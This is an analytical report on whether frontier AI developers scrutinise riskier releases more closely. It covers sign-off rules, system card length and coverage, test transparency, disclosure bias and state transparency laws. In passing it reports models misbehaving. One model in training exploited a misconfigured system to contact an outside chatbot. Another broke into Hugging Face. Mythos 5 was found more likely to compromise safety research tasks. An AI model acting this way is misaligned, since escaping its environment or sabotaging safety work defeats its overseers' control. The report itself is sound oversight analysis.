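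### Tests that can block a model

A blocking evaluation is a test that a model must pass before the company can take the next step. OpenAI requires Astra and similar models to pass one for alignment before staff can use them internally. 日本時事新聞 reports that some of OpenAI's tests before internal use check whether a model will get round security restrictions, and others replay staff coding sessions to see how the model behaves.

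A required test is closer to scrutiny than a signature is, because somebody has to run it. OpenAI introduced this requirement for its most capable models, which fits the claim that developers review riskier releases more closely. But OpenAI's safety overview for Astra did not give the pass mark or name anyone who could waive the test.

Whether an evaluation can block a release depends on who can waive a failure and whether the pass mark can change afterwards. Suppose a model passes if it breaks the rules in fewer than 1% of test runs, and a new model breaks them in 1.4%. If nobody can waive the result, staff have to retrain the model. If an executive can waive it, the test is only advisory. The company could also raise the pass mark to 1.5% after seeing the result and truthfully report that the model passed. Outsiders could rely on the evaluation much more if the developer published the pass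 mark in advance and later reported how many models had failed.

### The sign-off ladder

The table lists the rules from the least to the most demanding situation. At OpenAI, "same approver" means the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and leadership decides.

| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI | Does the approver change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model below the thresholds | Responsible Scaling Officer approves the release | Advisory group recommends, leadership decides | Starting point |
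| Model helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons | Same approver, stronger safeguards | Same approver, Safeguards Report, stronger safeguards | No |
| Model helps experts create new biological threats | Same approver, safeguards cover more uses | Same approver, safeguards needed during development | No |
| Model can fully automate AI research | Outside review if the Risk Report is significantly redacted | Same approver, safeguards needed during development | No |
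| Decision relies on competitors' risk | Board and Trust must approve the Risk Report | Same approver, public announcement | Only at Anthropic |

At both companies, more dangerous releases get more safeguards, but the danger alone never changes who must approve them. The approver changes only under the marginal risk rule.

A lack of more senior sign-off for riskier releases is weaker evidence against the proportionality claim than it seems, because the most senior people may already approve everything. If a chief executive signs off every release, the company has no one more senior to bring in for a dangerous one. Another company could let a product manager approve minor updates and require the chief executive's approval only for major models. The second company's sign-off would rise with the stakes, but the chief executive would approve dangerous models at both companies.

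The evidence approvers must see varies more. At OpenAI, the advisory group gets test results for every covered model but a Safeguards Report only for models that cross a threshold. For High and Critical models, the framework also calls for a report on safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. An outsider could compare these documents across releases if OpenAI published them in full.

"Leadership" is also too vague for comparing releases. If the chief executive approved Astra and a deputy approved the less dangerous GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's sign-off was stricter for the riskier model, but nobody outside the company would know.

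Rules elsewhere can be even vaguer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that developers' policies share, including intentions to set up internal and external oversight and commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities emerge before safeguards are in place. The useful details about sign-off are who can order a halt and who can end it.

### Approval in practice

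There seems to be no published count of how often system cards name the approver, record dissent or report a refusal. Disclosure varies even among the best-documented releases. When OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, it wrote "we believe" and named no person or committee. Anthropic was more specific about Mythos Preview: research leadership reviewed the result of the 24-hour check before internal use began. Outsiders learned the approvers' role, but not whether anyone had argued against going ahead.

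Companies may well record dissent privately. OpenAI's framework requires it to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and staff can ask for a summary. The company also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but not who approved them or who disagreed. The clearest published reservation came from an outside organization, Apollo Research, which declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported this in the system card.

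System cards are particularly poor evidence of refusals because companies rarely publish them for models they withhold. Suppose one company considers 25 models, refuses to release five and publishes a card for each of the other 20. A second company considers 20 models, approves them all and publishes a card for each. An outsider would see 20 cards from each company and couldn't tell which one had refused any releases. Mythos Preview is a rare exception because Anthropic published a card while withholding the model from the public.

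Developers sometimes admit that they broke their own rules. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The missing techniques matter more than the delay, because a model can look safer than it is if testers don't get its best performance. Anthropic now commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review can confirm that the required people approved a report, but it doesn't cover whether their decision was justified.

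OpenAI's rules for stopping a model during training have been tested more directly. In August, OpenAI said that its most serious alerts go to staff at once, and that staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule is strict because the people who want to continue must prove that it is safe. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a badly configured system to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours.

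If this was one of the most serious alerts, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI's wider response was much stronger. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, so somebody there evidently had the authority to halt a lot of expensive work.

A rule can also fail because the company misjudges the model. The Next Web reported that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Most steps on the sign-off ladder depend on the same kind of judgement, so a company that thinks a model is harmless has no reason to apply the stricter rule.

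### What another signature adds

Suppose specialists spend 1,000 hours testing a model and miss a dangerous ability. The chief executive spends three hours reading their report and approves the release. If the company also requires approval from an eight-member board, and each director spends three hours on the report, the review gains 24 hours of senior attention. But the directors are reading about tests that staff already ran, so they won't discover the ability unless one of them asks for a test that the specialists didn't think of.

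The extra signature can still be useful. Directors don't have to meet a launch date, so they may find it easier to refuse. Staff may test more carefully if they expect hard questions, and if something goes wrong, it is clear who accepted the risk. These are mostly gains in accountability. They lead to more examination only if the approver sends the report back or staff work differently beforehand because they expect questions. A long list of signatures could make things worse if each person assumes that the others have checked.

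The specialists' work in finding out what a model can do matters more than the number of people who approve its release. If OpenAI did dissolve its preparedness team in July, as The Next Web reported, the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership could keep approving models as before, with fewer people finding out what those models can do.

Companies can also have more people examine a release without requiring their approval. Anthropic must share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice a mistake. In November, OpenAI signed agreements for four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR, to study its models from inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

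Apollo's team of six will spend four months checking, among other things, whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for working against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. OpenAI's system cards have not given outsiders a record of such refusals.

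## How deep the published documentation goes

Outsiders get most of what they know about a review from the system card. If a developer examines a dangerous model more closely, it should have more to report, so the depth of the documentation can indicate how closely it looked. But a company can easily lengthen a system card without doing more testing.

Coverage, methodological detail and verifiability are more useful to know than a card's length, which is often all people mean when they call it "deep". Coverage is the range of risks and kinds of test that the developer reports on. Methodological detail lets a reader understand how each test worked, and verifiability means that someone outside the company can check the results. Each needs its own score, since a developer could publish 300 pages about tests that nobody else can repeat.

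### Page counts at Anthropic

Developers write their cards in different styles, so it is safest to compare lengths within one company first.

| Anthropic card | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | About 6 |
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | About 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 245 |
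| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 232 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319, later 317 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | About 145 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 194 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 212 |

The page counts for Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 come from dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), ypyl's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) and allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) gives 319 pages, but the last page of Anthropic's revised version is numbered 317.

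The cards grew longer over time. In September 2025 the alignment section of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card took up about 65 pages, more than ten times the length of the whole Claude 3.5 Sonnet card. Anthropic's models also became more dangerous over these two years, but the cards would probably have grown anyway, as Anthropic developed new tests and added subjects such as model welfare (whether a model has interests that people should respect). A chart of the series up to June 2026 could therefore seem to support the proportionality claim even if Anthropic did not review riskier releases more closely.

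Comparing cards from about the same time removes most of this problem, and the results are mixed. Anthropic published the Opus 4.7 card nine days after the Mythos Preview card. Opus 4.7 was the less capable model, but its card was only 13 pages shorter. The gap was much larger in June, when the card for Sonnet 5, which Anthropic said did not advance its capability frontier, was less than half as long as the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

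Then in September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which outperformed their predecessors on most of its evaluations, with a card about a third shorter. That card is 20 pages shorter than the one for Opus 4.7, a weaker model. Anthropic may have moved some material into its August Risk Report or edited more tightly, so the card's length doesn't show that it reviewed the new models a third less closely.

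Many of the published pages have little to do with danger. The last ten pages of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview contain summaries of interviews with the model about its circumstances, a list of websites blocked during a benchmark, and notes on software used in a coding test. Much of the text also changes little between releases. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the June card, skips parts because its author had already been through "very similar documents" for three earlier models.

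The contents lists of three recent cards show where the pages go:

| Pages on | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks and hacking | 25 | 39 | 45 |
| Alignment | 31 | 41 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 17 | 29 | 27 |
| Ordinary capabilities | 30 | 43 | 40 |
| Whole card | 145 | 194 | 212 |

Anthropic published these cards within about nine weeks and gave them nearly the same layout. The cards for more capable models have more pages on catastrophic risks and hacking, and the share of the card given to these topics rises from 17% to 21%. This supports the proportionality claim only modestly, because there are three cards and the other sections mostly grew too.

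An outsider who wants a length score should count the words about dangerous abilities and safeguards, leave out appendices and ordinary benchmarks, and note which version of the card they used. A higher count alone shouldn't earn the developer credit. The count is mainly useful for flagging cards that need a closer look because they are much shorter or longer than neighbouring cards.

Differences in length between companies' system cards mostly reflect house style. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The contents list in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) ends at page 42, so Anthropic's Opus 5 card is more than four times as long. But the gap is less than two to one on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, the subjects that matter most here, which take up about 22 pages of OpenAI's card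 and 39 of Anthropic's.

### Which tests the developer reports

Coverage is better evidence of scrutiny because each additional kind of test takes work. To score it, an outsider can draw a grid with a row for each risk (biology, hacking, misalignment and so on) and a column for each kind of test (automated tests, expert red-teaming, trials with human participants, outside testing, monitoring of internal use, and attacks on the safeguards). A box gets a point if the card includes a result for the released version, or an explanation of why a result from another version still applies. A skipped test gets no point, even if the developer had a good reason to skip it, because the score is meant to count the checks that were done.

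The boxes for human testing in biology provide some of the best public evidence for the proportionality claim. Anthropic ran only automated chemical and biological tests on Sonnet 5 "because Sonnet 5 does not push the capability frontier". It held no expert red-teaming sessions or uplift trials for that model, but it had held expert red-teaming sessions and two separate uplift trials for Mythos Preview. The cards for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also include biological tests run with people. Anthropic therefore appears to have followed its stated rule, using expert time, its scarcest resource, on the models that advanced its frontier.

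Claude Opus 5 is a harder case. Anthropic reported that it performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated chemical and biological tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic had found it unusually hard to decide whether Mythos 5 crossed the threshold for novel weapons, yet the Opus 5 card's table of contents lists only automated biological tests. But Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this field, and said it may skip uplift trials when they are unlikely to change the risk assessment.

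Basing human testing on the jump in capability instead of the danger is a reasonable way to save experts' time. But once Anthropic has done human testing on one very dangerous model, it could release several more of similar ability with automated tests alone.

A developer can also report less on a danger once it has accepted that the danger may be real. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card that if a model passes a threshold but the necessary safeguards are in place, the company may give less detail on whether the model passed, because the answer then matters less to its overall assessment. An outsider who scored only capability tests would see coverage fall as stakes rose, even if the company had moved its effort to testing the safeguards, so the grid needs a column for safeguards.

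Tests can also disappear from one card to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. Results were substantially worse than for GPT-5 Thinking on two sets of tests, one about scheming and one about memory. After reading samples by hand, OpenAI concluded that faulty grading probably explained much of the decline, and said it would leave both sets out of future cards until it had better versions. The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it, but the scheming tests cover one of the more serious risks, so the grid should keep an empty box for them until OpenAI reports them again.

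### Whether readers can tell how a test worked

Readers can't judge what a test score means unless they know how the developer ran the test. STREAM, a reporting standard for automated chemical and biological tests, can be used to grade how well a report explains this. Its first version has 28 criteria, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. They include whether the report gives the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards that were active and a comparison with human experts. A report gets full, partial or no credit on each criterion that applies.

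*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to score the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report independently, then all three discussed the differences and voted on the few they couldn't resolve. They also sent their scores to the companies for comment.

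OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any one test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. No company gave an example question, a full description of how it had drawn out the model's best performance, or a concrete result that would have proved its conclusion wrong. The gap between OpenAI's two scores (55% and 36%) is larger than the gap between its higher score and Anthropic's best (48%), so anyone comparing releases this way should use the same test each time.

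Missing detail in a published report can hide an increase in danger. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using an easy format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later required models to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had not ignored SecureBio's recommended format, which was published after OpenAI's report. Someone who read only that report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

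Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. The results looked much more alarming when Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, because the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

Even a well-described score may not be comparable with the same model's score on the same test in another system card. GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, in its own card. The GPT-5.5 card, published seven weeks later, listed GPT-5.4's score as 55.7% because OpenAI had recomputed the results with an updated version of the test.

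The STREAM comparison measures transparency. It can't show whether detail increases with stakes, because it covers one model from each of three companies in a single season. The standard's first version also leaves out red-teaming and uplift trials, which are the tests Anthropic reserves for its most capable models. But an outsider could apply the standard to several model cards from one company and see whether the more dangerous models get fuller descriptions. Two of the criteria would also help measure other aspects of scrutiny. They cover whether the report states how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether it describes any notable disagreements about those results.

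### Whether anyone can check the results

An outsider can measure verifiability by listing the main safety conclusions in a card and scoring each from 0 to 2. A conclusion gets 0 if readers have to take the developer's word for it, 1 if a named outside organisation checked it, and 2 if anyone with ordinary access to the model could repeat the test.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula assessed the documents and did not test the models. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal software, private methods, very large amounts of computing or settings that the public can't use. The other companies' cards had similar problems. Anthropic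 disclosed more than OpenAI and Google did about contamination, which happens when test answers get into a model's training data, but it had stopped publishing some details.

Simula also criticised Anthropic for reporting a bad result beneath a "reassuring headline". The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The criticism is about emphasis, since Anthropic did publish the result, but someone who read only the executive summary could score the card higher than its contents deserve.

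Like the STREAM comparison, this one is mainly about transparency. Verifiability may even fall as stakes rise, because developers measure dangerous abilities on versions without safeguards, which they can't responsibly give to everyone. Any user could check whether Fable 5 refuses a request, but only a few partners could find out how Mythos 5 would have answered it. For the most dangerous models, a score of 1 may be the best outsiders should hope for on questions about dangerous abilities, and the useful comparison is how many conclusions a named outsider checked.

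One short passage in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card had more effect than most of the other 300 pages. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had added measures that made Claude less effective when people asked for help developing frontier language models. Jonathon Ready spotted this detail and Willison drew attention to it. Simula objected that Anthropic did not explicitly tell users when the measures were applied. By 11 June, Anthropic was sending such requests to an Opus model instead and notifying people who used its apps. A score based on page counts or checklists would have given the passage very little weight.

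### Two studies of many models

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, automated the scoring of model documentation. Their software searches for public documents about a model, and three language models then rate each item on a list as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Each item's majority rating counts towards a score out of 100. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Leading developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The worst gap was in information about deceptive behaviour.

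Comparing documents is tedious because their section names vary so much. The study also found 947 different section names in 100 model cards on Hugging Face, with information about how to use a model appearing under 97 of them.

The total score is a poor guide to how much is at stake with a model. Cyber risk is worth 5 points, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together another 5, while training data and its processing are worth 13. A developer could publish nothing about weapons or hacking and still score 90. The weights are also the same for every model, whether it recognises images or writes exploits. An outsider could learn more by counting only the points for critical risks and checking whether a single company's scores rise from its safer models to its more dangerous ones.

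Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing proportionality in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They studied the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and three-quarters of the 500 had cards with fields about safety. The researchers measured depth by counting words related to safety and governance, then checked whether the cards of more popular models had more of these words.

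A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the differences in documentation depth (R² < 0.01). The developer's identity mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

This relates to stakes only through the number of users, so it is weak evidence on whether developers document dangerous abilities more fully. Counting keywords is also crude, because a general warning can contain plenty of them, and Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections consist of such warnings with no test behind them. The finding about developers is more useful, because if documentation habits differ this much between companies, an outsider who pools their cards could easily mistake those differences for a response to risk.

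### When there is no card

In spring 2025, some releases had no card to score. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but published only a short card in April, and the report that Reed and colleagues studied is dated 27 June. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. Omitting the card for a less risky model is at least consistent with the proportionality claim, but the delay for Gemini 2.5 Pro is not, because it was Google's most capable model. California and the EU now require developers of the largest models to disclose safety risks.

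### OpenAI's Pro versions

It is harder to say whether a card is missing when a company sells one model in two strengths. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the much more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, and published a card for Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous kinds of work, including biological research and hacking. To the best of their knowledge, OpenAI had released it without any safety evaluations.

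They had noticed the problem by accident. While running a biology test, they used GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which cost $6,000 and produced surprisingly high scores. When they looked for OpenAI's results to compare, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card either.

The critics' evidence about GPT-5.4 Pro was indirect. The model scored 83.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, against 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and also led on a test of finding information online. Neither test measures danger, so the critics were inferring that a model this good at reasoning would also do well at virology. They thought it highly unlikely that the model would cause a catastrophe, largely because of the filters OpenAI already runs. They were concerned about the precedent and the lack of data on how capable the best systems had become.

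A reader replied that Pro seemed to be the same model as Thinking, with added software that runs several lines of reasoning and picks the best. On this view, OpenAI had already tested the model, and if Thinking is safe even when an attacker builds software around it, it should be safe when OpenAI does. In its GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI similarly described the next version of Pro as the same underlying model with more computation, and treated the ordinary model's safety results as "strong proxies".

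Arithmetic supports parts of both positions. Suppose a model solves a hard task in 10% of attempts and can recognise a correct solution. If it makes 16 independent attempts, its chance of solving the task at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. A card with only the single-attempt score would badly understate what Pro can do. But anyone with access to Thinking could run it 16 times and keep the best answer, so most of the extra danger would exist even if OpenAI never sold Pro. The gain is also much smaller on tasks where the model can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

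OpenAI had another good reason to worry less about GPT-5.4 Pro. It already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in both biology and cybersecurity and had applied the matching safeguards, so a somewhat better score from Pro would probably not have changed the requirements unless it approached Critical. But OpenAI had also accepted that results for the ordinary model are sometimes not enough. It wrote in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card that other scaffolding (software built around a model) could bring out more capability than its tests had, and it had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 separately for biology because the ordinary version was near the High threshold and extra computation could raise the scores.

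The critics later acknowledged in a prominent correction that Pro versions had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro, that other people had pointed this out before, and that Pro was probably "just fancy scaffolding" on top of Thinking. They admitted that they should have looked harder into what Pro was, and one of them agreed that "system" would have been a better word than "model". But they kept their main recommendation that a small outside team test any major release that lacks a substantive card. They argued that people who want to misuse AI will use the best system available, and that outsiders can't easily verify OpenAI's decisions about when Pro needs its own results.

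The correction shows that OpenAI had not put a wholly untested model on sale. It remains unclear whether the extra computation made GPT-5.4 Pro meaningfully better at biology or hacking. OpenAI could have settled that question by rerunning a few tests and publishing the scores.

For scoring, Pro counts as a release because it is a new configuration that users can buy. It should get credit for the ordinary model's tests only if the developer says the results carry over and explains why. For tasks where repeated attempts help, the developer should repeat the test on Pro or have allowed the ordinary model a similar number of attempts. OpenAI came closer to this with GPT-5.5, seven weeks after GPT-5.4. The company wrote that it evaluates Pro separately when the setting could "materially impact the relevant risks", and it marked those evaluations in the card, so outsiders can count them and see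 which risks they covered.

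## How disclosure practices distort the comparison

Two researchers noticed that OpenAI's Pro versions had no system cards only because they had run a test on the wrong model. Most gaps in the public record are harder to spot. A system card that omits how long an evaluator had access to the model looks much like any other, and a release with no published access window is left out of the comparison.

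These gaps can cause disclosure bias, the distortion that arises when what people publish differs systematically from what they withhold. If the gaps were random, they would matter less, because outsiders who knew the windows for four releases out of ten would have a rough but unbiased estimate. But if developers tend to publish long windows and testers tend to complain about short ones, the public figures can show a pattern that the reviews don't have. miclchen warns, alongside the list of testing times, that many models had outside testing of undisclosed length, so the known figures may not represent the industry.

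### Who decides what outsiders learn

Developers write the system cards, so they decide most of what is disclosed about reviews. A company has a good reason to mention a long review of a dangerous model and little reason to mention a short one, so its omissions probably make riskier releases look more closely reviewed than they were. There are exceptions. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and that Apollo refused to assess it. A company that withheld such facts would look better, so comparisons between companies can be biased against the more open one.

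Evaluators know how long they had a model, but they often can't speak freely about it. Some sign agreements that limit what they may publish, as Apollo did for its work inside OpenAI. Evaluators also need the developer's goodwill for access to its next model.

This dependence can also change which evaluators have inside knowledge to report. Suppose ten organisations test models, and each year developers stop inviting two that complained in public. After three years only four still have inside knowledge, and none of them has ever complained. Outsiders would hear fewer complaints even if access had got worse. Fear of exclusion can also stop evaluators from complaining, even if developers never exclude anyone.

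Evaluators have a stronger scientific reason to report their testing time when it was short, because a short test limits what the results can show. METR, for example, wrote that its work on o3 and o4-mini took "only three weeks", and that it did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week. The testing times in evaluators' own reports are therefore probably shorter, on average, than the times evaluators actually get. Evaluators also leave out refused requests and poor access, which makes their access look better than it was.

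Governments withhold test results, and sometimes the fact that a test took place, for national security reasons. They are most interested in models with dangerous abilities, so this secrecy mostly affects high-stakes releases and makes them look less closely examined than they were. Outsiders sometimes learn about government access only because the company mentions it. In July 2026, for example, Google said it had given the US government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

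Staff who talk to journalists usually do so because they think something has gone wrong, so press reports over-represent short reviews, particularly of models that people already worry about. These reports are also hard to use in a comparison. For example, the testers who told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks did not name the models, at least in print.

Outsiders may be starting to learn less through this informal channel. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI dismissed the three in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust". One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI said that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Whichever account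 is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders, so a drop in complaints after that date would be poor evidence that reviews had improved.

### How the same reviews can support opposite findings

Suppose a developer has four high-stakes releases and four low-stakes ones. In each group, it gives outside evaluators windows of 5, 10, 15 and 20 days. The mean is 12.5 days in both groups, so the developer doesn't adjust its windows to the stakes. Suppose also that outsiders know all four low-stakes windows.

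If the developer publishes only high-stakes windows of at least 15 days, outsiders see windows of 15 and 20 days, which average 17.5 days. If the developer publishes none of them, but evaluators complain to the press about every window of 10 days or less, outsiders see windows of 5 and 10 days, which average 7.5 days.

| High-stakes windows that outsiders see | High-stakes mean | Low-stakes mean | Apparent difference |
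|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 12.5 days | 12.5 days | None |
| Only those of 15 days or more | 17.5 days | 12.5 days | 5 days longer |
| Only those of 10 days or less | 7.5 days | 12.5 days | 5 days shorter |

A careful analyst would find support for the proportionality claim in the second row and evidence against it in the third, even though the developer reviewed its models the same way in both cases.

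The false difference arises because the developer or the evaluators treat the two groups differently. If the developer hid every window under 15 days in both groups, both means would be 17.5 days and outsiders would correctly see no difference. But applying the same rule to both groups can still shrink a real difference. If the high-stakes windows were 10, 15, 20 and 25 days, their true mean would be 17.5, five days above the low-stakes mean. With windows under 15 days hidden, outsiders would see means of 20 and 17.5, a gap of 2.5 days, or half the true gap.

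Developers and testers probably disclose testing windows differently for riskier and safer models. A riskier model gets more attention from journalists and critics, so its developer has more reason to advertise a long window and its testers have more reason to complain about a short one. These disclosures bias the comparison in opposite directions, and outsiders can't assume that the biases cancel out.

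### How much the missing releases could hide

An outsider can work out how far the undisclosed windows could shift the mean by giving them the most extreme values possible. Suppose 4 of 10 high-stakes releases disclose their windows, with a mean of 10 days, and any window must lie between 0 and 30 days. The four known windows add up to 40 days. If the other six were all 0, the true mean would be 40/10, or 4 days. If they were all 30, it would be (40 + 180)/10, or 22 days.

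Now suppose developers disclose review times for 4 of 10 low-stakes releases, and those times average 8 days. The same calculation gives a true mean for all 10 of between 3.2 and 21.2 days.

Outsiders can't tell from the published figures whether high-stakes releases get longer review windows than other releases. They seem to get two days more, but the true difference could be anywhere from 18.8 days more to 17.2 days less.

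If developers disclose review times for a share *p* of releases, and those times average *m* days, the true mean for all releases lies between *pm* and *pm* + 30(1 − *p*). The width of this range depends only on the share of releases with undisclosed times, so 40 disclosures out of 100 would leave the same uncertainty as 4 out of 10. If developers disclosed times for the same share of both groups, outsiders would need figures for about 94% of releases to tell from a two-day gap in the published means which group got more review time on average. For a ten-day gap, they would need a little over 75%.

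These bounds are very cautious. The difference would reach its lower bound only if a developer gave outside testers no time with six dangerous models and a month with six harmless ones, which is hard to believe. An analyst could reasonably assume that the hidden windows are closer to the published ones. If the hidden windows in each group averaged within five days of that group's published mean, the true difference would lie between 8 days more and 4 days less for high-stakes releases, so its direction would still be unknown. To conclude that riskier models get more time, the analyst would have to assume that the hidden averages are within about 1.7 days of the published ones, and nothing in the public record justifies an assumption that precise.

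Outsiders can't remove this uncertainty with better statistical methods. They need either more disclosures or a good reason to think that the hidden cases resemble the known ones.

### What state laws make developers publish

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) is in force. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has extra requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is close to the proportionality claim, but the law doesn't require developers to disclose the figures outsiders would need to test that claim.

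A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report, which can be included in the model's system card, has to summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law doesn't define "extent", so one company could list every evaluator with dates and types of access, while another could write that two outside organisations had tested the model.

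The report must also give the release date, but it doesn't have to give the date testing began. Without that date, readers can't calculate how long the review took.

SB 53's definition of deployment would help researchers keep restricted releases in their data. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Claude Mythos Preview, which only partners could use, would therefore probably count as deployed.

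California gets more information privately. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual report on incidents, but it will anonymise and combine the information, so outsiders won't be able to connect an incident to a release. As developers shift more of their checking to before release, they may report a growing share of it only to the state.

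New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the same summaries as California's law and uses the same undefined word, "extent". Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will need the state's agreement to change the schedule for their private summaries.

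The most useful difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act. The department might be able to define "extent" as the number of testing days, the version tested and the type of access. If it did, outsiders could compare external testing across all covered releases.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the first state to require independent safety audits. The act takes effect in January 2027 and annual audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The auditor will check whether a large developer followed its own safety framework and will examine its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. These audits could become the best public evidence on sign-off, because an auditor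 can ask who approved a release. But the auditor may report on the company as a whole, without details of each release.

The Illinois auditors will be more independent than today's evaluators in some ways. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer still hires the auditor every year, so an auditor who wants the job again has a reason not to be too harsh.

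A Senate draft bill would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If Congress passed it without reporting rules similar to those in state laws, developers could publish less while reviewing their models just as closely as before.

### The EU Code and the unpublished US tests

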